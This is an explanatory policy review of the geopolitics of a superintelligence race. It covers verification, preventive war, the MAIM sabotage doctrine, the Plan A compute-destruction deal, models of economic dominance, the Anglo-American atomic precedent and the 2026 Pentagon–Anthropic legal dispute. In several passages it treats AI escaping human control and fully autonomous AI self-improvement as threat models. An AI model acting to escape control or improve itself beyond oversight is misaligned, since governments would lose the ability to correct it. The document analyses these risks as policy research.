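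A verification system could provide some of the trust that rivals lack. But inspections that reveal enough to prove compliance may also reveal military secrets, according to research that Katzke and Futerman draw on. Inspections work best when outsiders can tell a technology's military use from its civilian use, and when the technology is not spread throughout the economy and armed forces. AI in general meets neither condition. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would meet both, because it would need enormous data centres that satellites can see and would not yet be part of ordinary economic life. They admit that this could change if developers learned to train such systems across many small sites or with much less computing power.

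Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who developed the theory of these two tests, are less hopeful. In their contribution to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, they place AI in an arms control "dead zone" because its civilian and military forms are often identical. They suggest that leading states and companies instead form a cartel with standards, such as watermarks or separate hardware, that would make military AI recognisable. That might make inspections easier, but it would not stop a race to superintelligence inside a commercial laboratory. Frontier developers now train general-purpose models in large commercial data centres, so satellite images could reveal the building but not what the company was doing inside.

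Inspectors could also reveal too much. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, rivals take more risks when they know each other's capabilities. In a trust dilemma, each side needs to know whether the other is racing, but may be safer not knowing how close the other is to winning. If Washington and Beijing ever negotiate the details of inspection, they will have to find a way to verify the first without revealing the second.

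## The view that trailing states will threaten or attack the leader

Governments that distrust each other may never agree to hold back. Writers who take the fifth view think the leader still might not be free to race, because a losing state could try to stop it by force. Some see this mainly as a danger. Others think the threat, if governments handled it carefully, could slow everyone down without requiring much trust between them.

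A trailing state could choose war without being reckless. A government considering war compares it with the peace it expects, and a bad enough peace can make even a very risky war look acceptable. Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, gives the example of Japan, which launched a disastrous war in 1941 out of strategic desperation. He thinks Chinese leaders might feel similarly desperate if they faced a decisive loss in the race to AGI.

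### Why the leader's promises might not help

The leader may not be able to prevent an attack by promising to treat its rivals well after it wins. Theorists of war call this a commitment problem. When power is shifting fast, the rising side cannot credibly promise restraint, because it will soon be strong enough to break its word. The declining side knows this and may prefer to fight while it still has a chance.

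Suppose a leader and a trailing state are dividing a prize worth 100, such as influence over the world after the race. If they settle peacefully, each gets a share that matches its chance of winning a war. A war would reduce each side's payoff by 15, whoever won. The two are evenly matched today, but the leader's AI will soon cut the trailing state's chance of winning to 10%.

| Trailing state's position | Today | After the shift |
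|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning a war | 50% | 10% |
| Share in a peaceful settlement | 50 | 10 |
| Expected value of war | 50 − 15 = 35 | 10 − 15 = −5 |

If the trailing state waits, it will end up with 10, so it does better by fighting today for an expected 35. War today is worth 35 to the leader too, so both would prefer a deal that gave the trailing state 40 and the leader 60. But after the shift, the leader could get 90 by renegotiating or 75 by fighting, so it would have no reason to settle for 60. In this example, the trailing state does better by fighting whenever its chance of winning is about to fall by more than 15 percentage points. A slow decline is less dangerous than a sudden one, because the trailing state keeps a good share for longer and may catch up or find allies.

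AI could make the problem unusually severe. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, an essay for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), Delaney finds it hard to imagine an American promise that would still bind after the United States had gained a decisive advantage. The United States could perhaps build the promise into its AI, like the guarantee against attack proposed for middle powers, but Delaney doubts that Washington would constrain itself so tightly.

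China might hope to catch up, but Russia has a much weaker AI industry. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) suggests that a state like Russia might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models.

Nuclear weapons weaken this argument. James Fearon doubts that AI could disarm a nuclear power. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, he compares conventional war to a wrestling match, which depends on size and strength, and a nuclear crisis to an auction, in which a weaker side that cares more can keep raising the risk. North Korea has a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. If such weapons kept the trailing state's share at 40 in the example, it would lose only 10 by waiting, which is less than the 15 it would lose by fighting. Its losses in a nuclear war would also be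 far greater than 15. China and Russia may therefore have less reason to attack than the example suggests, provided their leaders trust their arsenals to keep working.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Sabotage might still be worthwhile for the trailing state even when war is not. Suppose the state has a 50% chance of preserving the even balance by disrupting the leader's project. Its expected share then rises from 10 to 30, so sabotage is worthwhile if its total losses, including those from any retaliation, are below 20.

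In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) base a theory of deterrence, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), on this motive. They expect rivals to sabotage any state's aggressive bid for sole control of superintelligence, by means ranging from covert interference with training to physical attacks on data centres. If each superpower expected its rival to wreck such a project, neither would have much reason to start one. Schmidt and Wang had earlier pressed Washington to spend more on military AI, and Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit.

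MAIM's name recalls mutual assured destruction, in which neither nuclear superpower dared attack because the other would retaliate, but MAIM relies on pre-emption. A state disrupts a project because the project looks dangerous, so the threat can work even if the victim never learns who was responsible. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons.

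For deterrence to work, states must be able to see roughly what their rivals are doing and have some way to stop it. The leader also needs to know what would provoke an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja propose "intelligence recursion", meaning fully autonomous AI research, as one red line. They think such research would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals time to respond. They want governments to discuss red lines in advance, agree on a series of increasingly serious responses, and eventually accept inspections.

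Each side's projects would also have to remain vulnerable to cyberattacks and other sabotage. If developers made them very resistant, rivals could threaten only missile strikes, a situation that *Against racing to AGI* (2025) considers dangerously unstable.

### Testing the argument

Delaney divides the case for MAIM into three claims, each assuming the earlier ones. He treats the United States as the leader and China as the state that might attack.

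| Claim | Delaney's odds | Reasons for | Reasons against |
|---|---|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if only the United States has superintelligence | about 70% | Automated research could make a small lead decisive, and China watches American progress closely | Nuclear deterrence may survive, and many influential people in China doubt that current methods lead to superintelligence |
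| China then attacks and delays American development by at least six months | about 60% | States take great risks to protect their sovereignty | China may fear escalation, expect to catch up, or see no clear moment to act |
| The United States backs down rather than risk a world war | about 60% | Voters care more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominance, and China may offer to limit its own AI | Development may survive the attack, or Washington may think China is bluffing |

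Multiplying the odds gives about a 25% chance that MAIM slows AI development by six months or more. The same odds imply about a 17% chance that China attacks and the United States refuses to back down. Not every such case would end in a world war, but the risk is uncomfortably close to the chance of success. The figures are one researcher's estimates, and the claims affect each other. For example, if U.S. leaders were sure that China would attack and that they would have to back down, they might decide not to race, or at least not openly.

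Delaney then separates two conclusions that readers often confuse. The descriptive one is that MAIM will prevent the United States from developing superintelligence alone. The normative one is that people should encourage MAIM, because the safest path is for both countries to advance slowly under the threat of sabotage. The descriptive conclusion could be true even if the normative one is false. Someone who thinks AI will almost certainly escape control without a long pause might accept some risk of war to get one, while someone who puts more weight on the danger of nuclear winter might not. The choice also depends on how one views sharing the future with China, since both powers would survive a successful standoff.

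In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr rejects both conclusions. He argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, and that neither would know when to attack. He expects each side would watch the other with something close to paranoia. In his view, the Cold War stayed peaceful because neither side could escape retaliation by striking first, whereas MAIM makes striking first a policy. He also expects superintelligence to arrive unevenly and in many small steps, so no single moment would justify an attack.

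Mazarr of RAND proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI, and that the United States invest enough to avoid falling far behind while making its society and AI infrastructure more resilient. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also favours resilience over trying to win the race or limit its pace.

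Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most of the dangers critics attribute to MAIM come from the race itself. They argue that states will want to sabotage a threatening project with or without a written doctrine, and that agreed warnings and inspections would make them less likely to act in panic. This is a fair answer about motives, but under MAIM governments would also have to prepare for attacks and leave their own projects exposed, which adds danger if Mazarr is right that progress will be gradual. Under Mazarr's alternative, a state that came to expect permanent defeat could still break a promise not to attack.

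### Would faster development be safer?

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous time is the long, uncertain period before AGI arrives, when states may misjudge each other's abilities and intentions. She assumes that full AGI is still 15 to 30 years away. She points to the crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba between 1945 and 1962, when the nuclear powers were still very unsure of each other. Faster development could shorten the period before AGI if governments and companies could observe each other's test results and computing power. AGI might then help prevent wars by simulating how a rival would interpret a blockade or how sanctions would affect its economy.

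Miles Brundage, another contributor, thinks speed is the problem. Companies already cut corners on safety and security to keep up with competitors. The nuclear powers spent years developing doctrines and diplomatic habits that made their standoff fairly stable, but AI could change the balance of power within weeks. He also warns of a "flash war", in which automated systems on both sides escalate before any human understands what is happening.

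Kreps has a good answer to wars that begin with a misunderstanding, but the commitment problem can cause a war even when neither side misunderstands anything. In the example above, the trailing state does better by fighting even though both sides know every number. Showing it exactly how far it will decline could make an attack more likely. Greater speed might leave it too little time to prepare an attack, but would also make its decline steeper. Her argument is more convincing if the major powers reach each milestone at about the same time, as Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe assume in the same collection.

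Mueller describes three ways to discourage an attack: protection, threats of retaliation, and reassurance. A government can combine them, but some measures conflict. For example, hardening data centres makes an attack less likely to succeed, but leaving them vulnerable may reassure a rival that it will not be dominated. Threats of retaliation work poorly against sabotage that nobody can trace. Mueller also advises the leading state not to exaggerate what AGI could do for its armed forces when its rival is insecure. The US government could follow this advice, but AI companies seeking investment have a strong incentive to exaggerate.

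### What allies would do

The possibility of sabotage makes it riskier for a country to side with the leader. The data centres that helped the United Arab Emirates get American models, for example, could become targets in a serious confrontation. Spreading AI infrastructure among allies would make the leader's programme harder to destroy but would also expose more countries to attack. Host countries would probably want firm promises of protection, and some might decide that the computing power was not worth the risk.

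Some of the leader's allies might quietly welcome a delay in its AI development, but few would help China attack the country that protects them. Hendrycks and Khoja expect even allies to be gravely concerned if a state began fully automated AI research, because they would suffer too if it lost control of the AI. Allies that supply the leader's chips or chipmaking machines could slow it by withholding them, with much less risk of war than an attack would carry. Russia would have more reason to help China, although a Chinese monopoly on superintelligence would threaten Russia as well.

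Allies might also make an attack less likely by joining the leader's project. Mueller suggests that a multinational project could reassure China even without Chinese members, if China believed that the other partners would restrain the United States. The partners would need real influence over how the AI was used, which the United States may be reluctant to give.

### Using the threat to enforce a deal

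The threat of sabotage could also support joint restraint between rivals that find it hard to trust each other. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario subtitled *Plan A*, describes what its forecasters think should happen. In it, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), written by a contributor to the project, the two countries would trace about 98.5% of existing AI chips and move almost all of them to data centres that the other side could inspect. They would then raise a shared limit on AI capabilities. The forecasters calculate that a country that cheated would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage with the hidden 1.5%.

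The deal depends on "mutually assured compute destruction", which Zvi, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, calls a version of MAIM. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* explains that the United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, while China would put its own in Canada. Each side's chips would also need regular permission messages from the other. If either side cheated, the other would stop the messages and destroy the cheater's data centres. Neither side would have to trust the other's promises about how it would behave after winning, as long as it could detect cheating and respond before the balance of power shifted.

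Under such a deal, Canada would host Chinese data centres so that its closest ally, the United States, could destroy them, and Mongolia would host American ones so that China could do the same. Forethought suggests that neither superpower should have a military presence near its own data centres, so that it could not defend them after cheating. Astral Codex Ten adds that other countries would get data centres, access to AI and a share of the wealth for following the rules, but would have little say in what the rules are.

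If Europe caught up and became a third frontier power, some of its data centres would presumably be within American reach and others within Chinese reach. The United States would then need China's help to punish European cheating, and could not stop China and Europe from cheating together. The joint frontier project that some middle powers want could therefore make a deal between the superpowers harder to enforce.

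Forethought is most worried that nobody would carry out the threat. If the United States cheated, China could punish it only by accepting the loss of its own data centres. Both countries would still have chips in protected storage, but the American stock would be about ten times as large as the Chinese one, up from roughly twice as large before the destruction. China might also have to destroy American chip factories and robots to prevent rapid rebuilding, and expect the United States to do the same to China's. Forethought suggests letting highly reliable AI systems carry out the attack automatically, which would make the threat more credible but take the decision away from people.

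The deal's collapse would also become more dangerous over time. The plan pauses progress in software but lets computing power grow about a hundredfold by 2033. Forethought uses the forecasters' estimate that each tenfold increase makes a runaway burst of AI progress about five times faster. If the deal failed in 2033, such a burst could be 25 times faster than without the extra chips, and each side would have more reason to fear that the other would start one first.

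Washington and Beijing would also have to accept the terms before either could enforce them. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the plan attracts China by giving it access to algorithms and time to catch up, the concessions Washington is most likely to refuse. But Beijing would see a deal that preserved a decisive American lead as containment.

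## Would the first to build it dominate, and would it share with allies?

A country deciding whether to back the likely winner needs to know how much the winner would gain and how much of that would reach its allies. If the winner's lead would be partial or brief, the country could keep dealing with both sides and lose little.

CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), by Jacob Stokes, assumes AGI is imminent or already exists and asks what it would do for the country that had it. Stokes thinks dominance would not follow automatically. The country would have to find valuable tasks that AGI could do more cheaply than the alternatives, then turn the results into wealth, influence or military strength, and this might not always work. He names five ways a country could gain or lose power. The effects and limits in the table also draw on the wider debate.

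| Mechanism | Possible effect | Possible limit |
|---|---|---|
| Economic growth and productive capacity | The leader outproduces its rivals | Power plants and factories take years to build |
| Influence over the global information environment | The leader's AI shapes what people abroad read and believe | Governments can block foreign services, as China already does |
| New military capabilities | Better weapons, planning and cyberattacks | Armed forces must buy and absorb them, and rivals have nuclear weapons |
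| Misalignment or loss of control | AI harms the country that built it, and perhaps everyone | Slower development and shared safety work |
| Downstream political effects | Job losses and unrest weaken the leader at home | Programmes that cushion the shock |

Stokes then follows the two superpowers through four phases: both pursue AGI, one is on the cusp, one has it, and both have it. An ally's position would change with each phase. It has the most bargaining power in the first, while the leader still needs chips and sites. In the third, it learns whether the leader keeps its promises. In the fourth, it could again make the two suppliers compete for its business.

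The shift from one phase to the next may go unnoticed. *Se Cina vincesse corsa all'Ia?* (Il Quotidiano del Sud, 2026) reports that Stokes considers AI harder to monitor than a nuclear programme because chips, data centres and skilled staff all have civilian uses. He also discusses American strikes on a Chinese project that was about to succeed, though he has since stressed that he does not recommend them. Strikes would carry the greatest risk of escalation and might fail, since a country could copy its AGI or move it elsewhere.

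### When a lead feeds on itself

The case for dominance rests mainly on AI that improves AI. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, models what this could do to national incomes. The RAND model compares a leader and a follower by the quality of their AI, how widely they use it and how much hardware they have. Left alone, each gap shrinks as the follower imitates and invests. But a country with better AI uses it more, and wider use produces experience that improves the AI further. While hardware is plentiful and AI does not improve itself, an early lead grows if

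β × ρ > *a* × *b*

Here β is the strength of the feedback from use to quality, ρ is the strength of the feedback from quality to use, and *a* and *b* are the rates at which the two gaps would otherwise shrink. If both gaps shrink at 20% a year, the right-hand side, *ab*, is 0.04. The lead then fades if both feedbacks are 0.1, since their product is 0.01, but grows if both are 0.3, since their product is 0.09. If AI improves itself strongly enough for the quality gap to widen on its own, the lead grows however weak the other feedbacks are.

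Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with settings drawn at random from wide ranges. The lead faded in about a fifth of the runs. In about half, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. In the rest, the gap widened slowly, and after 20 years the leader was on average about 30% richer.

These shares depend on the ranges chosen for the settings, so they are not odds. The self-improvement setting ran from −0.3 to 0.5, which gave about five runs in eight a quality gap that widens itself. Roughly 78% of those runs ended in a 100-fold gap, compared with 5% or 6% of the others. The result therefore depends almost entirely on whether self-improvement widens the gap between countries or just speeds everyone up.

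The upper limit of 0.5 is partly a guess. Sytsma assumes that automated research makes software progress four times as fast, that half of this progress matters for quality, and that the leader keeps a quarter of the extra speed after rivals have copied what they can. Nobody has measured this last fraction. The model also leaves out alliances and loss of control, and assumes that AGI can replace all human labour. Even with self-improvement, the runs that reached a 100-fold gap took about ten years on average, which would give other governments time to respond.

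### Why followers might stay close

*Against racing to AGI*, by the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, challenges the idea that the leader would gain a decisive advantage. Progress may be more continuous than advocates of racing seem to assume, so that no single level of AI lets its owner dominate everyone one level below. A country with AI at level 30 might defeat one at level 15 but not one at level 29. The leader would then need a long lead, and its rivals have several ways to shorten it.

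Rivals can distil the leader's models, sabotage its data centres or steal the models outright. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put AI companies' security in 2025 at level 2 or 3 on a five-level scale, where only the top level would stop a determined effort by a well-resourced state. But theft also requires preparation. Stokes wants the US government to get ready to steal or reverse-engineer Chinese AGI, because it has been decades since American intelligence agencies were organised to collect such secrets systematically.

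An AI might improve itself too quickly for any of these countermeasures to work. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that such rapid self-improvement would also make a government more likely to lose control of its AI, in which case it could not use the AI to dominate others.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's argument weakens the case for racing less than they suggest. In their final payoff table, mutual restraint and racing alone are both worth 3, mutual racing is worth 1 and holding back alone is worth 0. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But a state with these payoffs would do better to race unless it were certain that its rival would hold back, in which case it would be indifferent. If racing alone were worth 2.9, the state should hold back only if it was at least 91% sure that its rival would too. If it were worth 2, the state would need to be only 50% sure.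 They warn against relying on the exact numbers, and they add that racing makes the rival more likely to race. Still, modest doubts that the winner would dominate would not remove the temptation to race.

Some who expect a large American lead agree that copying is the main obstacle. Anthropic argues that the United States and its allies might lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months if they stopped distillation and the evasion of chip export controls. The company would profit from a crackdown on distillation, but its argument also implies that the lead would not last without one.

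Physical bottlenecks could also keep followers close. A Hoover Institution working paper (2026) lists constraints on the race that include the supply of electricians, public anger about data centres, and whether capital markets can finance up to $9 trillion of investment in five years. But a rich leader can outbid others for scarce inputs. In 80 of the 82 runs of Sytsma's model that reached a 100-fold gap without self-improvement, the leader got there by reinvesting its extra income in hardware.

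### From better AI to military dominance

Economic dominance would not necessarily let the leader give orders to its rivals. In *Engines of power*, Ding and Dafoe (2023) judge from earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity that a country is rather unlikely to convert AI into military dominance quickly. Armed forces need clever designs, but they also need weapons manufactured in large numbers. In ChinaTalk's *AGI and the Future of Warfare*, the political scientist Michael Horowitz questions the assumption that AGI will arrive at one moment and bring an immediate jump in capability.

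Superior intelligence may also be less of an advantage in war than in research. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* points out that adversaries in war quickly learn to be unpredictable. Suppose a defender can guard only one of two roads and chooses by tossing a coin. An attacker will pick the unguarded road half the time, however intelligent its planners are. The same limit would apply to an AI that only planned better than people do, but not to one that invented a way to see which road the defender was guarding.

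Katzke and Futerman think a decisive military advantage would require both a very sudden jump in capability and AI that undermines nuclear deterrence. The second condition is very demanding, because a government may refuse to risk even one major city in a war it expects to win. Suppose 100 of a rival's warheads survive a first strike, and the leader's defences have an independent 99% chance of stopping each one. The chance that at least one gets through is still 63%. To bring it down to about 1%, the defences would need a 99.99% chance of stopping each warhead.

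The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* argues that nuclear deterrence would not restrain a winner-takes-all race, because governments would fear losing their sovereignty more than nuclear retaliation. That may be right, but nuclear weapons could still protect the loser after the race. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949, yet the Soviet Union took control of Eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin. This is imperfect evidence about whether the first to build superintelligence would dominate, since the early American arsenal was small and superintelligence might be useful in far more ways than a bomb.

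A leader in AI seems unlikely to dominate China or Russia unless self-improvement is both very fast and very hard to copy. But most countries have neither nuclear weapons nor frontier AI, so a lead too small to disarm China could still let the United States dictate terms to its allies, or let China dictate terms to its partners. How much these countries gain by choosing a side depends heavily on whether the leader would keep its promises.

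### What happened to Britain's share of the bomb

Once the leader wins, it may no longer have a reason to keep its promise to its allies, and its promise to its rivals has the same commitment problem. The closest precedent is the atomic bomb, which the United States built with British help.

Britain was at first ahead in work on the atomic bomb. In 1941 its scientists concluded that a uranium bomb was feasible, and when Roosevelt suggested a joint effort, the British government responded coolly. Within about a year the American project was much larger, and its managers began to withhold information from the British. Churchill won back access in August 1943 with the Quebec Agreement. The two countries promised never to use the bomb against each other, and not to use it against anyone else or share its secrets without the other's consent. But Churchill let the American president decide Britain's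 share of the industrial benefits after the war.

Churchill and Roosevelt agreed in September 1944 that full nuclear collaboration would continue after the war. Roosevelt died the following April, and American officials could not find their copy of the agreement because someone had misfiled it. In November 1945 President Truman signed a new promise of "full and effective" cooperation, but within months he refused to help Britain design an atomic plant. In August 1946 he signed the McMahon Act, which made it illegal to give other countries most nuclear information. Congress had passed it without knowing about the Quebec Agreement. Senator Brien McMahon later told Churchill that the act would not have existed if the senators had seen that agreement.

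Britain's one remaining source of leverage was its claim on uranium from the Belgian Congo. In January 1948 it let the United States have its share of the next two years' ore and gave up its right to be consulted before the bomb was used, in return for limited technical information. Full cooperation resumed only in 1958, after Britain had tested its own atomic and hydrogen bombs and the Soviet Union had launched Sputnik.

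The United States still protected Britain by stationing bombers there and joining NATO, so an ally can receive protection without receiving the technology. Britain could also build its own bomb, because its scientists had worked on the American one and nuclear technology did not advance dramatically every few months. An ally shut out of self-improving AI might never be able to catch up.

### Making a promise hold

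Britain's experience suggests that a secret agreement between leaders gives an ally little protection. A treaty or law guaranteeing allied access would be harder to forget, and Congress would at least have to break it openly. The guarantee would still depend on future legislators and on how courts interpret any national security exception.

Allies might have a firmer claim if they owned some of the infrastructure. CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy* recommends that the United States rely less on traditional military alliances and more on economic networks that link states, companies and sovereign wealth funds through AI infrastructure. An ally that owned part of a data centre would be entitled to income from it, but if the data centre were in the United States, the ally would have to rely on American courts to enforce that right.

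A leader can also share models that it cannot take back. According to CNAS, Beijing's draft export controls of late 2026 suggest it may retreat from open-weight models. New rules could stop future releases, but countries that have already downloaded Chinese models can keep running them. The United States could likewise give allies copies of its best models to run on their own chips. But each copy would be another target for thieves, and in a fast race it would soon be out of date.

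Otherwise, allies have to rely on threatening to withhold things the leader needs, which works only until the leader can replace them. Suppose the leader would gain 10 a year for ten years by breaking its promises, but would lose 40 a year from its allies' retaliation until it found substitutes. If finding them took four years, the leader would lose 160 to gain 100, so it would keep its promises. If AI helped it find them in two years, it would lose only 80, so it would be better off breaking its promises.

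Chipmaking equipment gives a supplier more leverage over the leader than data centre sites do. Sytsma cites estimates of 2.5 to 6.5 years to bring a chip factory into operation, and 1.25 to 5.5 years for a data centre. The factory also needs lithography machines that the leader may not know how to make. Refined minerals can provide strong leverage too, though China holds most of that leverage. Programmable Mutter's *The twilight of tech unilateralism* describes how Washington softened its own threats after realising how much American industry depended on Chinese rare earths. A friendly supplier could try the same thing, but it would risk losing its military protection.

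Sytsma's model gives a rough idea of how much such pressure could achieve. In the simulation, the measures begin once the leader's income is five times the follower's. Sytsma was thinking of a rival's policies, but allies that withheld chipmaking machines would be trying something similar.

| Strongest version of each policy | 100-fold gap avoided, with self-improvement | 100-fold gap avoided, without it |
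|---|---|---|
| Restrict the leader's computing power, supply chains and infrastructure | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Limit the leader's access to other countries' markets | 0.8% | 19.3% |

In the model, withholding inputs works far better than refusing to buy. If AI can improve itself, even the strongest restrictions succeed only about a quarter of the time when they start early, and less often when they start later. Allies would therefore need to act while the leader's advantage still looked small.

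### What to watch for

The most useful evidence would be how many months followers trail the leader as AI takes over more of AI research. If they stayed a few months behind despite tighter security and fewer opportunities for distillation, self-improvement would probably be speeding everyone up. A growing lead would support the case for dominance. Sytsma would also track how fast countries deploy AI, how much they reinvest in hardware, and how much their models improve through use. The leader would have to grow about 26 percentage points faster every year to open a 100-fold income gap in 20 years, so national accounts should show the divergence long before it became extreme.

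Military evidence would be harder to find because governments would hide it. A reliable way to track submarines or mobile missile launchers would matter more than any benchmark score. If rivals suddenly built many more warheads or dispersed the ones they had, that might be a sign that they no longer trusted their deterrent.

The promise to share is easier to test, because the United States already restricts access to its models and chips. Allies would have some evidence that the promise could survive pressure if Congress wrote their access into law, or if Washington exempted them the next time it withdrew a model for domestic reasons. But no such test would show how the United States would behave once it no longer needed its allies.

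## Can governments command their developers?

If developers are powers in their own right, they should be able to refuse their governments and keep operating. In 2026 the US government clashed with Anthropic twice, first over uses that the company refused to allow and then over sales that it wanted to make. The government could stop sales within hours, but it did not get Anthropic to allow the disputed uses. For most purposes it didn't need Anthropic's agreement, because other developers were willing.

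### The two uses Anthropic refused

The Pentagon had been a satisfied customer of Anthropic. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), written by Judge Rita Lin in one of the company's later lawsuits, describes their relationship. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. The company obtained a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it reached a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Its terms always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical way to enforce the limits.

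In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous killing and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that lawmakers had not anticipated what AI makes possible when they wrote surveillance law. He offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier. According to Mondaq, a site that carries law firms' commentary, the Pentagon believed that a vendor should not dictate how the armed forces use a product they have bought. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put the "any lawful use" clause into every AI contract. After that, an exception for Anthropic would have encouraged other developers to ask for their own.

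Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. If Anthropic still refused, Hegseth would declare it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon's partners, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to comply. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that the company was a danger and the second that it was essential.

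Hegseth did not carry out the second threat, so nobody knows how well it would have worked. The government could perhaps have obtained the existing model on its own terms. But Claude models do not change once deployed, so Anthropic would have had to train a new one to remove its built-in restrictions. That would have required the company's researchers, who could have resigned.

Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply chain designation and said that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

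This boycott was much more dangerous to Anthropic than the loss of its contract. Harris and Cho report in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that the company's revenue was running at $14 billion a year in February, so $100 million a year from the Pentagon was about 0.7% of the total. But many large companies have some military business, and the boycott would have made them choose between that business and Anthropic. Over a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic in alarm, and the company feared losing billions of dollars in 2026 alone.

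Yet by May Anthropic's revenue was running at $47 billion a year. The publicity helped for a while, and on 28 February Claude became the most popular free app in Apple's American store. Anthropic says the designation cost it billions, and it may well have grown faster without the dispute, but the punishment did not cripple the company or make it give in. However, an injunction on 26 March had stopped the boycott by May, so these figures do not show whether Anthropic could have survived the full punishment.

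### How both rulings can stand

Hegseth had issued his designation under two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge it in a separate court for each. It won in California on 27 August and lost 2-1 in the federal appeals court in Washington on 25 September. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains how the laws differ.

| | California, 27 August | Washington, 25 September |
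|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, on military procurement | Section 4713, on federal supply chains |
| Who can pose a risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What counts as a risk | Sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion | Also covers someone who might "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Is a bad motive required? | Yes | No |
| Why the Pentagon acted, according to the court | Largely to punish public criticism | Because of the contract dispute |
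| Result | Designation, boycott and government-wide ban blocked | Pentagon may remove Claude and bar it from Pentagon work |

Lin found no sign that Anthropic would sabotage its own product. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, the Pentagon official who had written the case against Anthropic emailed Amodei that they were "very close here" on a contract. According to Mondaq, the government conceded that Hegseth had no authority to order the boycott. Lin ruled that the government had violated Anthropic's rights to free speech and due process, but stressed that the Pentagon could choose any supplier.

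The appeals court upheld Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk without needing to find sabotage. Judge Gregory Katsas held that Anthropic manipulates Claude, in the ordinary sense of the word, when it trains the model to refuse certain tasks. The government had by then abandoned its claim that Anthropic could tamper with the military version after delivery. The majority considered it enough that the company trained the model and could in theory send updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

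ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority had "no quarrel" with the California court's conclusions. The rulings only appear to conflict over the word "risk", because the two laws define it differently. The courts did disagree about why the Pentagon acted, but both rulings can stand because each decides on a separate designation.

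In practice, the Pentagon got most of what a customer could want but lost the power to drive other customers away from Anthropic. Its remaining ban covers the use of Claude "as part of the performance of" a contract, and that wording is vague. According to National Law Review, it is probably too early to say whether the ban covers a contractor's personnel software, and some contractors are likely to drop Anthropic altogether to be safe. A narrow legal power can therefore cause part of the boycott that Lin blocked.

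The ruling may matter more for other developers than for Anthropic. Judge Karen Henderson warned in her dissent that the government could now designate any contractor that enforces restrictions the government dislikes, even if those restrictions are lawful. By the majority's logic, a software company might be designated because it can cut off a customer who doesn't pay.

The case continues. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear it, arguing that the panel had turned a law "aimed at hostile foreign actors" against every government contractor (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the administration opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later, one day after Anthropic's shares began trading, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil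 Michael, said on television that the company was "definitely" still a risk. *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (Freedom Bunker, 2026) also quotes him as saying that the Pentagon no longer uses Claude for "war activities".

### What the other developers did

Hegseth had told Amodei in February that he had many other vendors, none of which had raised such concerns. OpenAI announced a Pentagon deal within hours of the break. Amodei told his staff that the deal's safeguards were "safety theater". Some users deleted ChatGPT in protest. By 1 May the Pentagon had agreed terms for classified systems with xAI, Google and six other technology companies, according to Harris and Cho.

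Developers that share Anthropic's worries face something like a prisoner's dilemma. If all of them refused to allow a use, the Pentagon would have to accept that limit or do without their AI. But a company that refuses alone loses the business and changes little, because a competitor takes its place.

The developers' employees were less compliant. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the Washington case, and so did four technology trade associations, according to the docket in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. They shared an interest in limiting what the government could do to the next company that refused it, even if their employers or members also wanted Pentagon contracts.

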